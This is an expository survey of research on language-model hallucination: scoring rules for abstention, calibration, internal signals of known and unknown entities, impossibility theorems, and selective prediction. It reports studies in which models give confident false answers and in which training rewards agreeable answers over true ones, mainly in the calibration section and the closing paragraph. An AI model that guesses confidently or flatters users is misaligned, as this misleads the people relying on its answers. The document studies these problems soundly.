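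### Telling a model what a mistake costs

The simplest test is to state the scoring rule in the prompt without changing the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) did this with four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the models answered 4,326 short factual questions under different instructions about abstaining. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being correct was above t. All four models abstained more often as t rose. But Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, each model scored lower than a program that always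 abstains.

Moon examined why models do badly under such rules, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 short questions. All 12 scored below constant abstention at t = 0.75. This alone doesn't prove that they decided badly, since they knew only 35% to 61% of the answers when they had to reply. The more telling results came from changes to the prompt:

- Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" at t = 0.75 raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.
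- With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although it should have raised it.
- Without the line, the higher target lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

One version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions. For example, it would answer a question at a high target after abstaining on it at a lower one. No fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify both decisions.

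In a further test, Moon showed each model a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the rule. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule exactly. These models therefore fail to apply the rule even when they don't have to estimate the probability themselves. They are much smaller than the leading commercial models, which did at least respond to t in the right direction.

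Studies of other models found similar results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated a penalty for wrong answers in each prompt and asked models for a numerical confidence. According to Moon, the models hardly changed how often they abstained when the penalty changed, but an outside program that withheld answers with low stated confidence improved the scores. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on questions about mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%, yet Moon describes the effect of such penalties on abstention as partial.

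A stated penalty might work better if training also applied it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained for one fixed penalty did well at high penalties, but a single model given different penalties in its prompts adjusted only weakly to them. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two targets, and it did not follow other targets consistently. A version trained on four targets answered fewer questions as the target t rose, but it still often broke the rule about which questions to answer.

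Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a paper on training one model for all confidence targets, describes two explanations from earlier work. One is that mixing many targets makes the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy. The other is that a single model lacks the capacity to do well at every penalty. Better training could overcome the noise, but if capacity is the problem, developers may need a separate model for each penalty.

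### What later training does to calibration

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice exam before and after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model on ratings of its answers. Before this stage, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its choices were right, but afterwards they matched much less well.

Kalai and Vempala present the loss of calibration as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk from December 2025, Vempala says later training destroys calibration and encourages confident guesses. Both accounts can be right, because a model can lose calibration in opposite ways. A model that replaces its invented birthdays with "I don't know" no longer matches the training text, but it makes fewer errors. A model that gives 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time is also miscalibrated, and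 it will answer when it should abstain.

Moon measured the harmful kind of miscalibration on multiple-choice questions. The gap between the models' average confidence and their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points larger after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers marked as better, than after the preceding training stage. The comparison covers four related training recipes and doesn't isolate the cause, so preference training may not have this effect in general. Calibration on four-option questions also differs from the calibration in the theorems, which concerns everything a model might write.

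### Known and unknown names inside a network

A model can abstain sensibly only if something in it distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split a layer's activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some directions were active mainly for known entities and others mainly for unknown ones, across all four categories.

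To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers altered it. Strengthening a direction for unknown entities made the chat version of the model decline questions about known ones, while strengthening a direction for known entities made it invent facts about unknown ones. The researchers had found these directions in the version without chat training, which suggests that chat training made use of an existing distinction.

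*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but answers that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

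The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model lacked the particular fact.

There is also evidence that a model's confidence in an answer affects whether it abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models first had to answer 1,000 questions, which gave a measure of their confidence in each answer. They then saw the same questions with the option to abstain. According to Moon, confidence predicted abstention even after the researchers controlled for the difficulty and topic of the questions, and an intervention in one model showed that confidence was a cause of abstention. But the confidence level below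 which a model abstains can be far from the one in its instructions. Moon cites a related result for GPT-4o, which declined to answer 47% of the questions when the instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

These findings and the experiments on stated penalties suggest that many false answers are avoidable. The networks contain usable information about when they are likely to be wrong, but training does not link that information well enough to whether they answer.

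### Errors that the account leaves out

The once-seen share has no bearing on errors about a text that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article states that the agency approved it in 2019. The correct fact is in the model's input, however rare it was in training. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that they have no statistical argument for such errors, because a program that can check a summary against its source could discard the false ones. The inequality about recognising valid text covers these errors, but it can't be used to predict how common they are.

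Faulty reasoning is also a separate problem. Cossio lists logical inconsistencies as a type of hallucination, while Kalai and Vempala note that many people would not call an arithmetic mistake a hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes output that is unfaithful to its context in its definition, and warns that such errors can grow when a model acts on them, for example by making a payment. A penalty for wrong answers helps mainly when the model is unsure. A model that misreads a contract or miscalculates but is still 99% confident in the result will answer at any of the proposed targets.

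Longer answers don't fit neatly into a scheme that scores each response as correct, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains a single falsehood, but concede that counting the falsehoods would be more natural. They also set aside questions whose intended meaning is unstated, such as one about "phones" from a user who means landlines. The best reply to that user may be a question, but the scheme gives no credit for asking one.

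## Must every computable language model sometimes be wrong?

For any computable language model, there is a set of correct answers that the model fails to match. The short proof defines the correct answers to contradict the model's and counts "I don't know" as an error, so it doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods about birthdays, court cases or anything else people ask about.

### An answer key built to contradict every model

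*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that takes any string of text, always halts and outputs a string. It represents the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output f(s) for every input s. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f(s) for at least one s.

The proof is a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models each answer the same three questions with whole numbers.

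| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 3 | 10 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 10 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | **9** |
| Correct answers, simple version | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Correct answers, stronger version | 5 | 4 | 11 |

The simple version adds 1 to each number in bold. Each model is then wrong on one question and right on the other two. For each question, the stronger version takes the largest answer from the models listed so far and adds 1. For question 2 this means the larger of A's and B's answers, and for question 3 the largest of all three. Model A is now wrong on every question, B from question 2 on, and C from question 3 on. If the lists of models and questions never end, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

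Xu and colleagues do the same with strings of text, replacing "add 1" with any rule that produces a different string. They give every training stage of every model its own row, so further training doesn't help. If a program can generate the list of models, then f is computable too, because a program can run the models and change their answers. One such list contains all models that run in polynomial time, and they note that the list includes every language model proposed so far.

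However, no computable f can make every computable model err, because the program that computes f would itself count as a language model and would make no errors. Xu and colleagues therefore let f depend on the model when they extend the result to all computable models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single f can make every computable model err infinitely often, but this f must be uncomputable.

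*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument but makes a mistake in the version meant to prove infinitely many errors. For question k, the proof contradicts the model whose number is the remainder of k divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof shows only one error for each model on the list. Xu and colleagues' construction doesn't have this problem.

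The theorem is most informative as a limit on learning. No fixed training procedure can learn the right answers for every possible f, however many examples it receives. For instance, Xu and colleagues show that for any computable model there is an ordering of items that it fails to learn. After training on comparisons between earlier items, the model is wrong about which of two new items comes first. The earlier comparisons don't determine the order of the new items, so Xu and colleagues can choose whichever order contradicts the model's answer.

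### Questions that no program can always answer

An older argument uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. No program can solve it in every case, so a computable model that always answers "yes" or "no" must sometimes be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues show that it must be wrong on infinitely many of these questions. If it made only finitely many errors, say 1,000, a programmer could store the corrections in a table and use the model for everything else, and the combination would solve the halting problem.

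*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) treats this result as standard and distinguishes it from the work of Xu and colleagues. In the halting argument, the correct answers don't depend on what any model outputs, but no program can compute them all. In the diagonal argument, the proof constructs the correct answers from the models' outputs, and a program may be able to compute them.

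This difference affects which real questions each argument covers. The halting argument applies to questions about whether a program will finish, and similar arguments apply to questions about whether one logical statement follows from others. Mohsin and colleagues point out that users naturally ask whether a loop will terminate. But the theorem doesn't imply that any particular loop is too hard for a model to judge, and a model can output "I can't tell".

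The diagonal argument doesn't identify any real question that language models must get wrong. It relies on facts chosen to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that the facts of medicine or history were chosen that way. Xu and colleagues do list some concrete tasks that polynomial-time models can't complete, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are about 10^15 such strings, so a fast model will fail. But it fails only because the task takes too long, and it could say so without misleading anyone.

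A computable model could correctly answer every question about birthdays or any other finite collection of facts, because a table could contain all the answers. The same is true of images made of whole-number pixel values. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) extends this point to all practical use, since real inputs have a limited length, although nobody could build a table that large.

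Storage is a more realistic limit for ordinary facts. Mohsin and colleagues derive this limit by counting. At most 2ᶜ different models fit in c bits, while m unrelated yes-or-no facts have 2ᵐ possible combinations of answers. If m is larger than c, there are combinations that no model of that size can reproduce. For example, a model with a billion 16-bit parameters can't store more than 16 billion unrelated yes-or-no facts. This limit is a reason for a model to abstain or look things up, but it doesn't force the model to invent answers.

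### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose that users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others wrongly makes infinitely many errors. But the probability that it answers a user's question wrongly is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the truth is and even if no program can compute it. Their theorem has three conditions:

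- the training questions are independent samples from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask later;
- every answer in the training data is acceptable;
- there is enough training data.

If we know a limit on how common long questions are, we can calculate in advance how much data is needed. Otherwise, some amount of data is enough, but nobody can say in advance how much.

The proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers. The program repeats the stored answer if a question is in its training data and outputs nothing if it isn't. For this to work, the data must include nearly every question people are likely to ask. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows with the number of possible questions, which is over 10^28 for questions of up to 20 characters made of letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better without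 further assumptions about the questions and answers.

They use the method to argue that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm and not the diagonal argument. They don't propose it for practical use. Their argument is convincing, because the diagonal argument doesn't establish how often errors occur. But their theorem doesn't show that errors can be rare with realistic amounts of data. The share of facts seen only once is a better guide to that. A low average error rate also gives little protection against someone who searches for questions that the model gets wrong, just as high accuracy doesn't protect an image classifier from attack.

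### When "I don't know" counts as an error

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure. They accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions are unanswerable. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against reading their statistical lower bound as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

The disagreement with Xu and colleagues comes largely from the definition of hallucination. They count any output other than the single correct string, whereas Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods and treat "I don't know" as a valid reply. If someone asks for a person's birthday and the correct output is "3 May", the reply "I don't know" is a hallucination under Xu and colleagues' definition but not under Kalai and colleagues'.

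| Reply | Any mismatch counts | Only plausible falsehoods count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | correct | valid |
| May 3rd | hallucination | valid |
| I don't know | hallucination | valid |
| 7 March | hallucination | hallucination |

Suzuki and colleagues allow several acceptable replies to each question. This lets them handle questions that have no yes-or-no answer, such as whether the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is true. An acceptable reply is that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it. If abstaining is always acceptable, and an empty output counts as abstaining, their memorising program never hallucinates, however little data it has.

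Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that once a model answers a question outside its training data, one can construct a ground truth f that contradicts the answer. This is correct, but it shows only that the answer would be false if f were the truth. A model that answers "7" when asked for 3 + 4 is not hallucinating merely because someone can define an f that gives a different answer.

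Although no computable model matches every possible truth, a model can avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining. A model that always abstains is useless, though. Imamura's main theorem concerns how many questions a model can answer without ever being wrong.

### Generating valid text without knowing the rules

A model that may choose what to say has an easier task than one that must give the single correct answer to every question. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies the easier task as a game. There is a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each an infinite set of strings, and the algorithm can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. An adversary secretly chooses one candidate, K, and shows its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes them all. At each step, the algorithm outputs a string that has not yet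 appeared, and it is never told whether that string belongs to K. The algorithm generates in the limit if, from some step on, all its outputs are new strings from K.

They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that, for some simple lists, no algorithm can always work out which candidate is K. Generation is possible because it doesn't require identifying K. For example, suppose the candidates are sequences of integers with a constant step that continue forever, either upwards only or in both directions. Once the adversary has shown 5 and 8, the step must be 1 or 3. K therefore contains 11, 14, 17 and so on, and the algorithm can output these without knowing the step or where the sequence starts.

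Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm looks for critical languages, which fit all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits. At step t, it considers the first t candidates, picks the last critical one and outputs a new string from it. K eventually becomes critical and stays so. Every critical language further down the list lies inside K, so from then on the algorithm picks either K or a language inside it, and every output is valid. Choosing the first candidate that fits the examples wouldn't guarantee this. If L₁ contains all whole numbers and K is L₂, the even numbers, no example ever contradicts L₁, and the algorithm might output odd numbers forever.

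The algorithm can't tell when it has reached this stage. If the list of candidates is finite, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough, but for some infinite lists no such number exists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extend the result to prompts that the algorithm has to continue. Any valid continuation counts, so the result doesn't guarantee an informative one.

The method may also end up using only a small part of K. A simple list of candidates shows why this can be unavoidable. One candidate is the set of all integers, and for every integer a, another is the set of all integers from a upwards. At each step, consider the set of all numbers that a generator might produce.

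1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. K may be the integers from 0 upwards, so a generator that eventually avoids invalid output must at some point stop producing negative numbers.
2. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the generator stops producing numbers below −1.
3. The adversary continues in the same way with −2, −3 and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K is all the integers. But again and again, the generator has excluded everything below the lowest number shown so far, which leaves out infinitely many valid numbers.

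A generator that never stops producing lower numbers would keep its full range, but if K has a lowest number, it would go on producing invalid output.

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also from 2024, notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether such a trade-off is necessary in general. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) addressed this question in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the result, for broad classes of languages any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The second failure, called mode collapse, may not matter much in an assistant, since few users need one that can produce every true sentence. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that a useful model must state falsehoods.

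### Other impossibility claims from 2025

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes a model's internal components as bidders competing to influence the answer. It lists four desirable properties: the components report their knowledge truthfully, the answer adds no unsupported confidence, every relevant component takes part, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows. It concludes that no way of combining the components can have all four properties when the components compete over the same fact.

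Karpowicz's impossibility argument for transformers concerns confidence. Suppose that two components, each on its own, would give the same answer a probability of 75%, with only two answers possible. If the network adds their scores before applying softmax, the probability rises to 90%. Karpowicz treats this kind of increase as confidence that the components did not supply. But 90% is correct if the components provide independent evidence and the two answers were equally likely to begin with. He says that the extra confidence may accompany a true answer, and that his theorems do not prove that every model must fail. The theorems concern his chosen rules for tracking confidence, so the impossibility in his paper's title doesn't follow if hallucination means a false statement.

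Bowen Xu assumes an "open world", in which the future may differ from the past. He accepts that a model can correct errors about facts in its training data, but he considers errors of generalisation inevitable, because no finite experience guarantees that a pattern will continue. His example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning until the farmer kills it. Xu's assumption does rule out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that a particular model will make an error, still less that it must state the error confidently.

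He replies that a system which abstained on everything outside its records would be useless. For example, it could not work out 1 × 2 even if its records included 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x. This example weakens his case, because the answer follows logically from the records. A system could give such answers without risk and abstain only where it would have to guess.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) claim in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* that retrieval offers an "absolute escape" from hallucination. They represent a model with access to documents as a machine with an oracle, an outside source that answers questions instantly. They define the truth as the oracle's answers, so a model that repeats them makes no errors. Their conclusion follows only from this definition. A search engine can return false or irrelevant pages, and a model can misread correct ones.

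Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem about all computable models does not apply to systems with retrieval or tools, because these receive information about f beyond the training examples. That is reasonable when people supply the information, as when someone adds a birthday to a database. Adding a calculator or a fixed database doesn't avoid the theorem, because the model and the tool together are still a computable system, to which the diagonal argument applies.

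## Can a system that says "I don't know" be trusted?

A system that says "I don't know" can be trusted to the extent that someone can check its answers or measure how often they are wrong. It can avoid all false statements by abstaining whenever it is unsure, but this leaves some questions unanswered. For questions about programs and proofs, no computable system can avoid all errors and still answer every question that has a provable answer. For everyday questions, the number it must leave unanswered depends on how well it can recognise its likely errors.

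### How much can an error-free system answer?

A system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so Imamura asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never give a false answer. The system is a program that always halts and outputs "yes", "no" or "abstain". It is sound if every "yes" and "no" is correct, and it covers a set of questions if it answers each one "yes" or "no".

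The limit on coverage comes from pairs of sets that no program can separate. Let A be the set of programs that output 0 when run on their own text, and B the set of programs that output 1. Many programs belong to neither set, because they output something else or never halt. Suppose a program F always halts, answers "yes" for everything in A and "no" for everything in B, and may abstain on the rest.

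1. Write a new program q. On input p, it runs F on p. If F answers "yes", q outputs 1. If F answers "no" or abstains, q outputs 0.
2. Run q on its own text. If F answers "yes" for q, then q outputs 1. That puts q in B, so F should have answered "no".
3. If F answers "no" or abstains for q, then q outputs 0. That puts q in A, so F should have answered "yes".

F is wrong or fails to answer in every case, so it can't exist. Logicians call such sets computably inseparable.

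Imamura's main example comes from arithmetic. The statements that the usual axioms prove and those they refute are also computably inseparable. A sound system that always halts must therefore abstain on some statement that has a proof or a refutation. It must abstain on infinitely many such statements, because a programmer could fill any finite number of gaps with a table of answers.

Some simpler theories don't have this limit. Presburger arithmetic has addition but no multiplication, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it. Tarski's procedure can also decide a class of statements about real numbers. Imamura adds that the existence of such an algorithm does not show whether a given language model will answer correctly.

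In full arithmetic, the difficulty is deciding when to stop searching. A program could list all proofs and answer as soon as it found a proof of the statement or of its negation. It would answer every provable or refutable statement correctly, but it would run forever on the others. With a limit of a million steps, it would always halt and never be wrong, but it would abstain on every statement whose proof takes longer to find. A higher limit would let it answer more statements, but no limit would be enough for all the provable and refutable ones. Imamura shows that for some harder pairs of sets, even a program that is allowed to run forever can't cover both sets.

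### One problem, many phrasings

People usually give the same answer to a question however someone phrases it. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, call this consistent reasoning. Their paradox is that a system can answer every problem in a collection correctly if it accepts only one phrasing of each, but must sometimes err or abstain if it accepts all equivalent phrasings.

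In one example, a patient receives two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second. The problem is to choose how long each should last so that she gets a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, she should receive only the second treatment, for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, any division of the time is equally good. Mathematically, this is nearly the same as the earlier problem, in which the solution depended on the sign of δ.

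In the earlier problem, the algorithm could read only digits, but here the question describes each rate by a program that prints, for every n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of that rate. A program that always prints 1 describes the number 1, and so does a program that prints 1 − 1/10ⁿ, so swapping one for the other rephrases the same problem. The system can also study the text of these programs, which may reveal more than the digits do.

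To see the first part of the paradox, suppose that the first rate is always 1, and that the second is either 1 or differs from 1 by 1/2ᵏ for some whole number k. Only one problem in this collection has equal rates. If the system has to accept just one phrasing of each problem, its designer can store an answer to the chosen phrasing of the equal-rates problem. For any other question, the system calculates the two rates more and more precisely until it can determine which is larger. If the equal-rates problem is phrased differently, the system runs forever, but it never gives a wrong answer.

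Second, a system that always answers, however the question is phrased, must be wrong infinitely often. A simplified construction shows how to make such a system fail.

1. Write a program P that describes the second rate. P contains the system's code and, by a standard programming trick, can refer to its own text.
2. To print its fraction for a given n, P runs the system for n steps on the question in which P itself describes the second rate. If the system has not answered yet, P prints 1.
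3. Suppose that the system answers at step k. If its answer gives the first treatment at least half a second, P prints 1 + 1/2ᵏ from then on. Otherwise P prints 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
4. In the first case the second treatment is faster, so the patient should not receive the first one at all. In the second case she should receive the first treatment for a full second. The system's answer is wrong by at least half a second either way.

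The fractions that P printed earlier are still valid because 1 is close enough to the final rate for every n below k. If the system never answers, P prints 1 forever and the rates are equal.

Bastounis and colleagues also use the system's own code to write questions that it gets wrong. In the programming language MATLAB, they can write such a question with at most about 3,300 characters more than the code. With a dozen more characters, they can write a trillion different ones. For a large system, they need only the part of the code that handles arithmetic.

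The system's task is easier than working out which problem each phrasing describes. For example, you can calculate zero times a number without knowing the number. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always identify the problem behind a phrasing, even if it also receives a correct solution.

### Checking and explaining the answers

The third part of the paradox is that, as in the earlier problem, no checking program can always determine whether the system was right, even when it has a correct solution to compare with. This is because a problem can have several solutions. Someone who knows that 7 is a correct answer to "name a prime number" still has to work out whether 91 is prime.

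Randomness doesn't help either. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no randomised checker can be right with probability above 1/2 on every question. If one could do this for some collection of questions, a program without randomness could answer them all correctly. It would go through the possible sequences of coin tosses, add up the probability of each verdict, and give the first verdict whose total passed 1/2.

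They conclude that an AI system can't be "almost sure" that it is right. The probability in the theorem comes from the checker's coin tosses on the hardest question in the collection, so a checker could still be right on 95% of the questions that people actually ask, which is what most users would mean by "almost sure".

The fourth part concerns explanations, here meaning proofs from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. A variation on the example shows how a correct answer can lack such a proof. Suppose the program for the second rate prints 1 while it searches for a contradiction in the axioms, and 1 + 1/2ᵏ if it finds one at step k. If the axioms are consistent, the rates are equal and "one second of the first treatment" is a correct answer. But a proof that the rates are equal would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind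 can't prove their own consistency. This result hardly limits explanations in the ordinary sense, because few questions in medicine depend on whether set theory is consistent.

### The "I don't know" function

According to the fifth part, a system that can give up can accept every phrasing and never be wrong. Given a question and a time limit, it calculates the two rates until it can tell which is larger, then outputs the right answer with a proof. If time runs out first, it outputs "I don't know". With a long enough limit, it answers every problem that has a single solution, but it never answers the equal-rates problem.

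Bastounis and colleagues describe such a system by its "I don't know" function. The function is 1 for a question that the system would answer with enough time, and 0 for a question on which it would always abstain. A program can confirm a 1 by waiting for the answer, but no finite wait can confirm a 0. They prove that a trustworthy system with a time limit exists for a given division of the questions if and only if two conditions hold:

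- a program can eventually confirm every 1;
- an algorithm can correctly answer all the questions marked 1.

Without a time limit, the system would need a program that computes the whole function, including the zeros. No such program exists for the treatment example. We can show this by changing P so that it also prints 1 + 1/2ᵏ if the system abstains at step k. A system that is never wrong and always halts must then abstain on this question, even though there is a single right answer.

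They call the ability to say "I don't know" the strongest form of trust possible, but their system could answer more questions. It always abstains when the rates are equal, even if both are given as 1 in the question. A system that also searched for proofs that the rates are equal would answer many of these questions, though not all.

Bastounis and colleagues apply the paradox to any artificial general intelligence, since it would have to reason as consistently as people do. This claim goes further than the mathematics supports. A person easily recognises when two descriptions give the same comparison between heights of 178 and 179 centimetres, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from doing so every time. The theorem requires consistency across all programs that describe the same number, which no person achieves. If the question gives the rates as ordinary fractions, a program can compare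 them.

They also tried a few treatment questions on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude. The chatbots answered one correctly and another wrongly. They also failed to check a different proposed solution to a problem they had solved. These questions weren't based on the chatbots' code, so the mistakes may have had ordinary causes.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, also allow a system to abstain, but compare it with a person who relies on it. They define three properties:

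- a system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain;
- a group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate;
- a system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system has all three. Suppose a system S always halts and answers questions about whether programs halt. A programmer writes a program G that asks S whether G always halts. If S answers "yes", G loops forever. Otherwise, G halts at once.

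1. If S answered "yes", G would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate S therefore never answers "yes".
2. Since S does not answer "yes", G stops.
3. Anyone who assumes that S is accurate can follow these two steps and prove that G halts. S can't give that answer, so it doesn't have human-level reasoning.

Trust is necessary because the proof assumes that S is accurate. People who doubted S would not know whether G halts. Accuracy is also necessary, because if people trusted S but it wrongly answered "yes", their proof would lead them to a false conclusion.

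The full theorem also covers systems that use randomness or don't always halt. In that version, G checks that every step in a written record of a run of S is valid, instead of running S itself. A similar argument applies to safety checks. If a program behaves harmfully exactly when S certifies it as harmless, then an accurate S can't certify it. The program is therefore harmless, and people who trust S can prove this.

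The problem also arises for questions with a time limit. For any number T, there is a program that runs S to check whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If S answers that it won't, the program stops at once. Otherwise it loops forever. If S gave that answer early enough, the program would stop before step T and the answer would be false. So if S is accurate, the program does not halt within T steps. This proof takes a few lines however large T is, but S has to run for almost T steps or abstain.

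Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that only have to be calibrated. If such a system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's true probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that runs the system many times to estimate p, then usually loops forever if p is above 1/2 and usually halts if p is below 1/2. Any positive p is therefore too far from the true probability, so the system can never answer "halts". The program then halts with probability at least 0.99.

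### Does the person have a real advantage?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are superior to machines, because people can see that certain statements are true even though a given machine can't prove them. A common objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan make a more limited claim. They compare people with systems that those people already assume are accurate, and say they don't want to argue that human reasoning is superior in general.

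In Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, the person has an advantage over S because G reacts only to S's answer. Another machine that assumes S is accurate could use the same proof to answer that G halts. They acknowledge that a new version of S could solve the old problem, although one can then write a new program that defeats it.

A person can be in the position of S too. A program could send a mathematician its own text, ask whether it will halt, and wait for her reply. It loops forever if she replies "yes" and stops after any other reply. If she is never wrong, she can't reply "yes". Her colleagues, who know that she is never wrong and that she will reply, can prove that the program halts. By the same standard, she would fall short of human-level reasoning.

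S may even be able to write out the proof that G halts if S is accurate, but it still could not give the plain answer "yes", because giving that answer would make it false. The theorem therefore limits our ability to certify programs that react to the certificate, and it does not identify a mental ability that machines must lack. It could become relevant if AI systems check software that itself calls those systems. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that such calls may not be implausible for general-purpose systems. They also accept that an accurate and trusted system could solve a vast number of useful problems.

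### Coverage against error in practice

Most practical systems don't have to be error-free. In selective prediction, the system gives each answer a confidence score and abstains if the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of questions it answers. If the scores are informative, it also reduces the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions. It has a 98% chance of being right on 500 of them, an 80% chance on 300 and a 30% chance on 200. If its confidence scores match these chances, the operator has the following choices.

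| Threshold | Questions answered | Expected wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 70 | 8.8% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 2% |

This works as long as answers with higher scores are right more often, even if the scores aren't calibrated. If an overconfident model gave scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 to the three groups, the operator could get the same results with different thresholds. The operator can choose the threshold by testing the model on a random sample of questions with known answers.

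The October results from Artificial Analysis show the same trade-off between two models. If partial answers count as unanswered, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions and was wrong in 24% of those answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 64% and was wrong in 8%. Per 100 questions, a filter that withheld 26 of Fable's 90 answers would match Carbon's totals if 17 of the 26 were wrong. Withholding 26 at random would remove only about 6 wrong answers.

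A confidence threshold gives much less protection against an attacker, because a perturbation can change the confidence score as well as the answer. The digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a threshold of 90% would have accepted at least three quarters of them.

Training models to decide for themselves when to abstain has had mixed results. In the 2025 experiments in *Honesty over Accuracy* and Moon's 2026 experiments, models trained for several penalties or targets followed them only loosely. An outside filter avoids part of this problem because the operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

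Users' preferences may also make models less likely to say "I don't know". Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many users preferred false answers, either stated confidently or given without any warning, to an admission that the model didn't know. Research by Sharma and colleagues (2024) suggests that the ratings developers use in training can be higher for agreeable or convincingly written answers than for true ones. A developer who trains a model mainly to please its users may therefore teach it to guess, even if it could recognise that it doesn't know.

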